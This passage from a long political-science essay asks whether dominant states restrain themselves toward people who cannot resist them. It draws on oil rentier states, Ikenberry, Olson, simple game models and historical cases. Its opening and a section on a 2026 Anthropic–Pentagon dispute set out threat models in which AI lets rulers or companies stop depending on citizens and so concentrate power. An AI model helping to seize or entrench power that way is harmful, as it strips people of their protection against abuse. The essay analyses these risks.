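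Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe an even slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. As AI takes over more of the work, each may respond less to what people want, and the changes may reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer rely on human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that taxed those companies might depend on them more than on voters. Elections and courts could continue throughout, and there might be no single moment when citizens had an obvious reason to rise up. That is a serious problem for Weingast's kind of protection, which depends on people recognising a violation when it happens and resisting it together.

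All these arguments assume that AI would do the work of taxpayers, soldiers and officials cheaply and reliably, and that a small group would control it. If many citizens owned shares in the AI economy, or if several branches of government controlled the military's systems, a president might still need many people's agreement. The arguments also assume that institutions decay when rulers stop needing people. This last assumption, at least, can be roughly tested against the history of states that depend on oil revenue.

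### What oil-funded states show

A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its people much. Political scientists call this a rentier state because much of its revenue comes from rent on a resource. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for internal security.

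Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that resource income makes countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may have been a dictatorship long before it found oil, so comparing it with a democracy such as Denmark is weak evidence that oil caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They generally found no such effect, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

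In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in many producing countries. Governments took over the industry during that decade, and the money began to reach rulers directly. This fits the rentier argument quite well, since oil that enriches a foreign company does not free a ruler from depending on taxpayers. But the finding rests on a few decades and on a group of countries that differ from others in many ways, so it has not ended the dispute.

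Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democracies. Kevin Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009) is more useful for understanding a powerful democracy that stops needing its citizens' money, because it found that nontax revenue made both dictatorships and democracies more stable. Norway, for example, was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Revenue that does not depend on citizens may therefore preserve the institutions a country already has. This would benefit the citizens of a democracy more than foreigners whom those institutions had never protected.

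Jeff Colgan found in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) that oil states whose leaders had come to power by revolution got into military disputes far more often than other states, while oil states without such leaders were about as peaceful as countries without oil. He argues that oil money lets an aggressive leader take risks for which his own people would otherwise punish him. This supports the realist Waltz's claim that an unopposed state follows its internal impulses, and suggests that the danger such a state poses depends heavily on who leads it.

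Oil money also leaves a ruler dependent on people in ways that AI might not. The shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and one of the largest armies in the region. In the autumn of 1978 his oil workers went on strike, which cut off most of the revenue. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and his government fell that day. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, the strikers and soldiers would have had much less leverage. The oil studies may understate what a government could do if AI supplied its army as well as its income.

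### A supplier that refused

The people who build the machines, however, may refuse to make them do everything a government wants. A 2026 dispute between the American government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested such a refusal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It would not allow Claude to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused.

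On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The following week Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. His department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, DC, because the government had relied on two laws.

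The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* (2026), she found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them. She noted that, days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

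On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would block other tasks. Anthropic may still ask the full court or the Supreme Court to review the decision. In MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), a spokesperson said that the department had stopped using the company's products.

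The dispute gives some support to each side. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for months and persuaded a federal judge that the government had punished it illegally. This suggests that AI had not yet made the government independent of the people who supply it. Yet neither court required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits, and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier, just as it could replace a single officer who refused an order. Suppliers would have much more leverage if they all refused the same uses, as Dragu and Polborn describe among administrators.

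More leverage for suppliers would also be risky. A company that can stop a government's systems from spying on citizens may be able to make those systems serve the company, one of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Voters did not choose the company's managers and cannot remove them, and foreigners have little claim on them either. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so a government could respect it fully while watching everyone else.

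## The reply from long-run self-interest

Defenders of long-run self-interest argue that a far-sighted dominant state will restrain itself from abusing foreigners even when no one inside it defends them, because abuse does it more harm than good over time. If it seizes a neighbour's fishing grounds, other governments may stop sharing intelligence with it, investors may move their money elsewhere, and its victims may wait for a chance to retaliate.

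This argument has an advantage over the appeal to norms, because a new president may not share the last one's conscience but will have much the same self-interested reasons for restraint. Defenders argue that a state usually spends more on forcing people than on winning their agreement, earns less from people it has impoverished, and may need the goodwill of others if it ever loses its lead.

### Why consent can be cheaper than force

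In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist John Ikenberry describes three choices open to a state that has gained a windfall of power by winning a great war. It can dominate weaker states by using its strength to prevail in disputes, abandon them and go home, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they willingly accept. They will be wary of such an order as long as they fear domination or abandonment, so the winner has to reassure them. It does this through what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, accepting limits on its own power in return for their agreement to institutions that will favour it for decades.

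Limits on what a winner can do make losing less dangerous. A party that loses an election can accept the result if the winner cannot use its term to abolish the opposition. Ikenberry thinks weaker states can likewise accept a strong state's leadership if shared institutions limit how much they can lose in any one dispute.

Ikenberry compares three attempts at this bargain. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain tried to bind the great powers together, but a proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the governments could not make binding commitments. Most of them were not democracies, and Tsar Alexander I ran Russia's foreign policy according to his own eccentric ideas. In 1919 the leading Western powers were democracies, and Woodrow Wilson had ambitious plans. Ikenberry believes a bargain was within reach, and blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of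 American power and the allies' conflicting interests. By 1945 the United States had a much larger lead over other states, and European governments were especially eager to bind it. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, NATO and several alliances in Asia.

Ikenberry concludes that a larger lead makes this kind of bargain easier, because the leading state is better able to give up immediate gains and the others are more anxious for a promise. Fiammenghi, by contrast, expects a state to stop compensating others once no coalition can defeat it. The two may have different situations in mind, since Ikenberry's leading state still wants something from the weaker ones that it cannot easily take.

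Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, adds that general rules save a powerful state from bargaining with every country separately. The state would win most of those bargains, but each one takes time and favours. During the occupation of Iraq, the United States had no NATO commitment to draw on, so it had to persuade and pressure its coalition partners to keep their troops there, including some partners whose voters wanted the troops back.

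A powerful state also finds it easier to get its way if others think it has a right to lead. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that a state without rivals still needs legitimacy to use its power effectively, and that only others can grant it. This gives them some influence. Such a state often seeks legitimacy by setting up institutions, which then become hard to control. For example, an official who takes her duties from the UN Charter will not always do what the governments that drafted it want.

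Finnemore thinks too much hypocrisy destroys the legitimacy of a state in this position, but a moderate amount helps it pursue its interests while still professing its ideals. Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) describes hypocrisy as central to Washington's ability to get other countries to accept its actions as legitimate. A government that praises human rights while arming a friendly dictator may keep much of its good reputation, but that does not help the people the dictator imprisons.

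How much a state will give up for legitimacy also depends on what it wants to do. Finnemore remarks, in a version of her argument published in a volume edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union would have used the same preponderance of power for very different purposes. The United States wanted partners for an open trading system. A state that wanted to clear a territory of its inhabitants would have much less use for others' approval.

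American restraint after 1945 is not a clean test of these ideas, because the Soviet Union gave the United States a separate reason to keep its allies happy. Ikenberry acknowledges this and gives more weight to the survival of the alliances and institutions after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Waltz explained NATO's survival by America's wish to keep its hold on Europe, which is also a kind of self-interest. The two disagree mainly about how far the arrangement restrained the United States. Ikenberry himself writes that the actual restraints on American policy in Europe were minimal. One of his critics writes in *Soft Sells*, in The Nation, that empire is sometimes just "domination in kinder and gentler form".

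Other scholars doubt that unilateral action harms a dominant state much. In *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, Brooks and Wohlforth examine the usual warnings, including that it will provoke a coalition against the United States and waste opportunities to cooperate through institutions. Their later book, *World Out of Balance* (2008), argues that these supposed constraints, including legitimacy, do little to limit American security policy.

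### How much patience restraint requires

A simple repeated game shows what this disagreement depends on. A dominant state deals with the same weaker countries in every period. As long as it restrains itself, it earns c per period. If it abuses its power, it earns a larger amount, g, once. The weaker countries then know that it will abuse its power and respond as best they can, and it earns p in every later period.

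The state's patience is its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit it will receive next period. A state with a δ of 0.8 values next period's 10 as much as 8 now. Restraint is worth c in every period, which adds up to c / (1 − δ). Abuse is worth g now plus p in every period after that. Restraint is therefore rational when

c / (1 − δ) ≥ g + δp / (1 − δ)

which rearranges, when g is larger than p, to

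δ ≥ (g − c) / (g − p)

If c is 10, g is 18 and p is 4, the threshold is 8/14, or about 0.57, so even a fairly impatient government should restrain itself. With a δ of 0.8, restraint is worth 50 and abuse only 34. If p is 9 instead, the threshold rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. The same government then gets 54 from abuse, more than the 50 it gets from restraint.

Once p reaches 10, abuse no longer lowers the state's later income and still brings an extra 8 at the start, so no degree of patience will deter it. If p goes above c, patience gives the state more reason to abuse, because a patient state cares more about the higher income that follows.

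Leaders may also be less patient than their countries. Suppose a president has a discount factor of 0.95 but cares only about what happens while in office, and has a 70 percent chance of still being there next period. The president's effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is high enough for restraint when p is 4 but not when it is 9.

The value of p depends heavily on whether the others can close their ports, expel the dominant state's troops, arm themselves or sell to someone else. It stays low while they can and rises as they lose these options. A state that can make everything it used to buy, and needs nobody's bases, will earn nearly as much after an abuse as before, even if weaker countries are just as angry as they would have been when it depended on them.

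In such cases long-run self-interest depends on countervailing power. The dominant state behaves well because others can still withhold something it wants, and the argument weakens as they lose that leverage. The reply is more distinct from an appeal to countervailing power when abuse harms the dominant state without anyone deciding to punish it.

### A ruler who expects to stay

If soldiers steal a farmer's harvest every autumn, he will plant less, even if he is too frightened to resist them. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this fact in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He contrasts roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down, keeps other thieves away and takes a regular share as tax. One of his examples is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he had fought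 a notorious roving bandit called White Wolf, and most people under his rule seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits.

Suppose people produce 100 when nobody taxes them, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. If a ruler takes 90 percent, they produce 10 and he collects 9. If he takes 50 percent, they produce 50 and he collects 25, the most he can get. He also receives half of any increase in output, so he will spend 10 on a road that raises output by 30. Olson calls this stake in everyone else's income an encompassing interest. Dourado explains in *An Olsonian puzzle* that Olson thought a self-interested majority in a democracy would tax less than a secure autocrat.

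The reply from self-interest works only if the ruler expects to stay in power for a long time. If an orchard is worth 100 and brings him 10 a year in tax, he gains more by seizing it if he expects to fall within five years, but more by leaving it with its owner if he expects to rule for thirty. A ruler nobody can remove is therefore safer for his subjects than one who fears a coup, though most realists would predict the opposite.

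But Olson's ruler looks after his subjects only as far as doing so increases his own income. A dominant state also has a much smaller share in foreigners' income than a ruler has in his subjects' income. If it gains 5 percent of a neighbour's extra income through trade and investment, it profits from paying for a harbour there only if the harbour raises the neighbour's income by more than twenty times its cost. It would also lose correspondingly little by ruining that neighbour.

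The ruler's stake shrinks further if machines replace people's labour, as Drago and Laine fear AI will do. Suppose a clinic costs 10 and keeps enough people at work to raise output by 30. A ruler who takes half of that collects 15, so he builds the clinic. If machines can do most of those people's jobs, the clinic might raise output by only 10. He would collect 5 and would not build it, although the patients need it as much as before.

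AcaWiki's summary of Olson's article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* notes that bands of hunter-gatherers had little reason to enslave one another, because people produced too little to cover the cost of subjugating them. Workers made redundant by machines might be safe from forced labour for the same reason. But they would still use land, water and electricity that a ruler with enough machines might want for something else.

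### Insurance against losing the lead

Ikenberry gives the United States much the same advice that the Melians gave Athens. American power will decline relative to that of China, India and others, so he thinks the United States should use its lead to establish rules that will still protect it afterwards. He concedes that this incentive would disappear if American officials thought their country's lead would last forever.

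Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, apply this idea to a model of world trade. In each period one country leads and chooses whether trade will follow rules, as under the World Trade Organization, or depend on bargaining power. Weaker countries prefer rules. An ordinary leader earns more in the short run by using its power, but rules are hard to rebuild, so a leader that drops them may suffer when another country leads.

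They find that ordinary leaders will keep the rules only if they are patient, leadership changes hands often enough, and the rules are moderately hard to rebuild. If rebuilding is very easy, a leader can safely drop the rules because a later one can restore them. If it is very hard, nobody will set them up in the first place.

In their main numerical example, each of two countries earns 1 per period under rules. Under power, an ordinary leader earns 1.1 and the other country 0.8. In a simplified version with the same payoffs, a country that loses its lead never regains it, nobody restores the rules once they are gone, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The leader's choice then depends on how long it expects to lead. Keeping the rules is worth 20. If the leader has a 5 percent chance of losing its lead each period, dropping them is worth about 19.1, so it should keep them. If the chance is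 1 percent, dropping them is worth about 21, so a selfish leader will drop them.

Carvalho and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary leader, however patient, will not keep the rules if its dominance is secure enough. In their simulations, the rules almost never survived when a leader had a 99 percent chance of remaining dominant from one period to the next. The insurance argument depends on the dominant state expecting to fall, whereas in Olson's argument subjects are safest when their ruler expects to stay for good.

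In their model, one kind of leader does want rules for immediate reasons, because it is so large that weaker countries won't deal with it otherwise. Without rules, the leader could change the terms once those countries' firms had invested in exporting to it, leaving them with nowhere else to sell. This supports Ikenberry's view that a bigger lead can make restraint more attractive. But the model assumes that the weaker countries are free to stay out and that the leader would lose something if they did. A fully dominant state might be able to compel them, or might not need them.

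Recent American trade policy is a problem for the insurance argument, because it suggests that leaders may not seek insurance even when their state would benefit from it. Carvalho and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 45 percent of the world's output at its peak after the Second World War and 26 percent in 2023, when China produced 17 percent. A prudent government in that position might want a strong trade court before China overtakes it. Yet the United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since the Obama administration, and since 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. American officials may be short-sighted, or they may think that the present rules favour China. Ikenberry revisited his argument in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) and described the first Trump administration as making a "radical assault" on the order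 he had praised.

### What defenders can still say

No government can know that its dominance is permanent. In the simplified version of the trade game, a leader should keep the rules if its chance of losing its lead in each period is more than about 2.6 percent. If it expected to earn nothing after losing its lead, instead of 0.8, that threshold would fall to about half a percent. Rulers have often been wrong about how long their empires would last, so a dominant state should hesitate before making enemies.

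Fear of revenge can also make a state more brutal. It can treat its possible successors well, or it can keep them from becoming strong enough to replace it, which is close to what Mearsheimer recommends. Restraint is the better choice only if it reduces the danger more efficiently than repression does. Even then, a dominant state has good reason to show restraint toward countries that may one day be powerful, such as India, but very little reason to show it toward countries such as Tuvalu.

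Defenders can also point out that force is a poor way to get some things states want. It is harder for soldiers to make a scientist share an idea they do not know she has than to make a miner dig. Many advantages of dominance also come without coercion. The international relations scholar Doug Stokes describes a type of leading state that recovers more than its costs through its position alone, and counts the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency among America's advantages. Foreigners hold dollars partly because they expect the United States not to confiscate them. A dominant state that profits from this kind of trust has something to lose even if nobody can fight it, but only while it values what trusting people provide.

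A last answer is that dominance may bring such large gains that sharing them would cost almost nothing. If a state's income is 1,000, leaving 10 for a weaker neighbour costs it 1 percent. If its income grows to 100,000, the same 10 costs it 0.01 percent, which its leaders would hardly notice. They would have little reason to take it, especially if doing so carried even a slight risk.

This reduces the sacrifice that generosity requires, but does not make generosity advantageous. In the repeated game, suppose that abuse brings 10.1 instead of 10 in the first period and exactly 10 afterwards. The gain is tiny, but a purely self-interested state will still choose abuse because restraint brings no benefit to offset it. A small amount of conscience would be enough to stop it, so the argument works best alongside the appeal to norms. The argument is also weaker for things that do not become more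 plentiful as a country gets richer, such as a particular strait, a holy city or the satisfaction of being obeyed.

### People the dominant state does not need

Prudence protects people to the extent that harming them would harm the dominant state. Ikenberry's own comparison of Europe and East Asia after 1945 shows how uneven that protection can be. The United States wanted a great deal from Western Europe, including a united front against communism, and accepted shared institutions to get it. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it made agreements with individual countries and kept more freedom of action. Similarly, in a model by Carvalho and colleagues, a leader may choose power even when the world as a whole would be better off under rules, because it does not count all the losses it imposes on others.

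A state guided only by prudence does not have to accept anyone else's standards or judgement. If it decides that an abuse is in its long-run interest, the victims can try to show that it has miscalculated. If it has not, they can offer no other reason that such a state would recognise.

In 1946, while the United States was building the institutions that Ikenberry admires, an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini, a remote Pacific atoll, to leave so that the navy could test nuclear weapons there. He told them it was for the good of mankind. The navy moved them to another atoll, where they were close to starving within two years. The United States exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini between 1946 and 1958 and later paid the islanders compensation. American planners had strong long-term reasons to consult Britain and France, but the islanders had no army, almost no trade and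 no prospect of becoming a power the United States would need to fear.

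## What dominant states have done when others could not stop them

Sceptics about accountability think a strong state treats others worse the less power they have to oppose it, so they would expect the people of Bikini to fare worse than the British or the French. Defenders of the three replies think a strong state's conduct depends more on what its people believe, how it is governed and what it wants.

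The most useful cases are those in which a state's conduct did not change with the opposition it faced. Evidence that a state behaves better as its lead grows, or spares people who cannot retaliate, supports the replies, while evidence that it abuses only such people supports the sceptics. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence, because the state may have had nothing to gain from abuse. Not every war is an abuse, either. American forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991 with the approval of the UN Security Council, and most Kuwaitis were glad of it.

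### How often one state comes to dominate

If Waltz is right that other states eventually match any state that grows too strong, weaker countries only have to hold out until that happens. Most of the evidence for his view comes from modern Europe, where coalitions formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests it on eight groups of states outside modern Europe. The earliest is the Middle East under Assyria, from 900 BCE, and the latest is East Asia up to 1900. The others include ancient India, China before its unification, and Rome during its rise.

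They classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if that state has independent neighbours at the edges, as Rome did. By this standard, their cases usually ended in hegemony. They suggest several reasons why coalitions against a rising power fail. Each threatened state would rather leave the fighting to another, and may not know which of its rivals is the real danger. The rising power can also buy some of them off and conquer the rest one at a time. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

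The eight cases, chosen partly because few international relations scholars knew them, are a fair test of a law that is supposed to hold everywhere. But they are not a random sample of history, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely the next dominant state is to last.

They also cover how hegemons arose more than how they behaved. China is probably the defenders' best case. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on East Asia, attributes the region's stability to China's power, to trade and to ideas of rank that put China at the top. In later work he counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. One was China's invasion of Vietnam, where rebels drove the Chinese out after about twenty years. Yuan-kang Wang disputes Kang's account in *Harmony and War* (2011), arguing that Chinese rulers took the offensive when they were strong and turned to defence when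 they weakened. China's treatment of its northern neighbours probably supports Wang's view. In the 1750s a Chinese emperor's armies destroyed the Zunghars, a Mongol people who had built a rival state.

Other governments' alliances give some idea of whom they feared. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over the past five centuries. In Europe, states often combined against a would-be hegemon. In the worldwide system of maritime powers, states did this much less often, and the coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller as power became more concentrated. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. David Blagden replied that much of the difference comes from geography, according to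 a notice from Oxford University's politics department (Oxford DPIR, *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*). His argument is close to Wohlforth's point about the two oceans around the United States.

The United States fits both explanations, so its lack of military opponents after 1991 does not show that it was especially benevolent. The alliance records also leave out most of the people a sea power could harm. Britain annexed much of India, whose rulers could not join a European coalition, but did not threaten to annex Prussia.

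### How often the United States has fought since 1989

In *Unrest Assured*, Nuno Monteiro found that the United States was at war in thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, which he treats as ending in 1989. By his count, that period made up less than 10 percent of the country's history but more than 25 percent of its time at war. The United States fought over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003.

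None of the United States' opponents in these wars had nuclear weapons. Monteiro defines major powers as states with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out attack by the strongest state, and minor powers as states without that chance. He counts every nuclear-armed country as a major power, including North Korea. The United States fought countries that could not deter it, as the sceptics would expect.

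But eleven of the thirteen years are 2001 to 2011, when the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and, for most of that time, in Iraq as well. The Afghan war followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and it might well have happened even if there had been another great power. Counting years also gives long wars more weight than short ones, although a war may be long because the other side resists effectively. Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory.

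*Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) avoids part of this problem by counting interventions rather than years at war. Its statistical models allow for other likely causes and for the tendency of one intervention to lead to another, and still show that the United States intervened significantly more often after 1990. This is good evidence that the United States used force more freely once the Soviet Union could no longer oppose it, but weaker evidence of abuse, because the total includes rescues and peacekeeping as well as invasions.

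### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building one. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States supplied the city by air.

The American nuclear monopoly is a favourite example of restraint, and there is some evidence that conscience played a part. In July 1948, when the armed forces wanted custody of the bombs, President Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Yet in September the National Security Council adopted a policy telling the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly if war came. Truman told his defence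 secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but would do so if necessary.

The American nuclear monopoly was also much less useful than it sounds. According to the historian David Rosenberg, the United States had the parts for nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers judged that even a successful attack on seventy Soviet cities would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that its army could still advance into Western Europe. Monteiro does not count these years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had clearly superior conventional land forces in Europe and Asia.

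NSC-68, the strategy review that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because it probably would not force the Soviet Union to give in, and partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. Since the practical doubt alone might have ruled out an attack, we cannot tell how much the moral objection mattered. The nuclear taboo cannot explain much of the decision, because it was only beginning to form.

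So the monopoly years are a poor test of what an unopposed state would do.

### Britain and the slave trade

The strongest evidence for the defenders is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which ran from 1807 to 1867. In the years before Parliament abolished Britain's own trade, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising. The Africans on those ships could not vote, buy British goods or send a navy, and no foreign power was pressing Britain to stop.

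Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich OECD countries gave an average of 0.23 percent in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease off West Africa.

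Naval patrols, diplomacy and legal costs came to only 0.05 percent a year. More than 1 percent came from two kinds of lost business, the slave trade itself and exports to the British West Indies. The figure for these losses depends on an estimate of what Britain would have earned had it never abolished the trade, which is much harder to know than what the navy spent. (The items in Kaufmann and Pape's table add up to 1.95 percent, although the stated total is 1.78.) Still, Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15 percent by 1850, and Kaufmann and Pape find no commercial or strategic gain large enough to make up for it. They report that historians now regard as discredited the older theory that West Indian slavery was already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism.

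Kaufmann and Pape think a general belief in human equality explains little of the abolition campaign either. Most Britons had long considered slavery wrong without doing anything about it. The committed abolitionists were mainly Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the established Church of England. They believed God would punish England for tolerating a wider corruption that included slavery, the aristocracy and the established Church. Their campaign benefited Africans, but its purpose was to save English souls.

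The Dissenters were never a majority, but after the Reform Act of 1832 they made up about 21 percent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties was at most 16 percent of the vote, so neither could risk losing the Dissenters' votes. Foreigners could therefore get help from domestic institutions, which had failed them in the trial of Warren Hastings, because they now had a bloc of voters behind them instead of one determined politician.

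Some members of Parliament may have needed no such pressure. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a study by Gwee and Tan of votes on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. If members voted from belief, the case supports the appeal to norms, and if they feared the Dissenters at the next election, it supports the appeal to institutions. Each motive probably influenced some members. In 1846, though, the demand for cheap sugar was stronger than either. Parliament stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than British sugar, and the growth of production in Brazil and Cuba drew in more slaves.

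Britain's treatment of other governments varied with their strength. In 1839 it authorised its navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. In 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and landed men to pursue slavers inland. Within months Brazil agreed to enforce its ban on importing slaves. But Britain suspended its search agreement with France in 1845, when French anger grew over searches of French ships. It also backed down when the United States objected in 1841 and 1858, although slavers were using the American flag to escape capture.

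Brazil had been importing tens of thousands of enslaved people a year, and few readers today will regret that Britain stopped it. But Brazilians had no court where they could challenge the bombardment, and another government might have been just as sincere about a worse cause. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a more critical account of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. The campaign shows that a very strong state can make large sacrifices for people with no leverage over it, and that a moral cause can lead such a state to coerce weaker countries.

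### The United States in Central America

If a large power gap were enough to produce abuse, the United States should have treated its southern neighbours about equally harshly for a century. Waltz finds little self-restraint in how it treated them, and plenty of evidence supports him. American marines occupied Nicaragua for most of the period from 1912 to 1933, and Haiti from 1915 to 1934. The Central Intelligence Agency organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, in 1954. In 1989 American troops invaded Panama, captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and took him to Florida for trial. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20, but this did not change the outcome.

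How harshly dominant states treated weaker ones varied a great deal, even while the gap in power stayed wide. In the 1930s Franklin Roosevelt's government adopted its Good Neighbor policy. It brought the marines home from Haiti, gave up its treaty right to intervene in Cuba and promised at inter-American conferences not to interfere in other countries' affairs. In 1938 Mexico took over the property of foreign oil companies, including several large American ones. The United States put economic pressure on Mexico but did not invade, and later accepted compensation far below what the companies wanted.

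Max Paul Friedman and Tom Long argue in *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (2015) that Latin American governments helped turn the United States away from military intervention in the region. Over several decades, these governments used conferences, legal arguments and publicity to make intervention more embarrassing and harder to defend. If Friedman and Long are right, countries with no hope of winning a war still had some leverage over the United States. Other explanations are that Augusto Sandino's guerrillas had made the occupation of Nicaragua costly, that the Depression left little money for interventions, and that by 1938 Roosevelt wanted friendly governments to the south in case of war with Germany.

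The Cold War then made matters worse for Guatemala. American officials feared that Árbenz would give the Soviet Union a foothold, and the Soviet Union was too far away to protect him. A rival great power can restrain a strong state in some places while giving it a motive for abuse in others. After the Soviet collapse, the United States supported the negotiations that ended El Salvador's civil war, and in 1994 it threatened to invade Haiti to restore an elected president the army had overthrown. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that American conduct always worsens as opposition weakens. They fit Waltz's narrower claim that internal impulses prevail, since the impulse to fight communism had gone.

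### What soft balancing did over Iraq

By 2003 no rival had the military power to defend Iraq against the United States, so opponents of the war had to use other means, which delayed it by several months. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq and warned of serious consequences if it did not cooperate. France, Germany and Russia then opposed a second resolution, which would have authorised war. The United States and its allies abandoned it on 17 March 2003 and invaded three days later.

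Turkey's parliament did more to hinder the invasion directly. The United States had asked to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and had offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March, 264 members voted for the request and 250 against, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority. The troops had to take the longer route through Kuwait, and most arrived after Baghdad had fallen. The refusal delayed the United States and forced it to use a worse plan, but did not save Saddam Hussein's government.

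The lack of international approval may have made the 2003 Iraq war more expensive for the United States. Other governments had paid roughly $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost it. In 2003 they paid very little, and American taxpayers bore most of a far larger bill. Some governments would have given less even with approval, because Iraq had not invaded another country this time.

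Scholars disagree about whether this was balancing. Kaufman and colleagues report that critics such as Lieber and Alexander consider it ordinary diplomatic friction. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the opponents acted for other reasons. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was fighting a close election in 2002 in which opposing the war was popular, and most Turks strongly opposed it. A government that refuses help because its voters dislike a war may not be trying to limit American power. Losing Turkish bases had the same effect on the United States whatever Turkey's motive.

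The three governments did not keep up their pressure, and in May 2003 they voted for a resolution that recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted most economic sanctions on Iraq. After that, armed Iraqis did the occupiers by far the most harm. Nearly 4,500 American service members died before the troops left in 2011, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians were killed, many by other Iraqis. The war probably made American leaders more cautious about occupying large countries. If so, the Iraqi resistance helped protect other countries from occupation, though it came too late to help Iraq.

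### Venezuela and Greenland in January 2026

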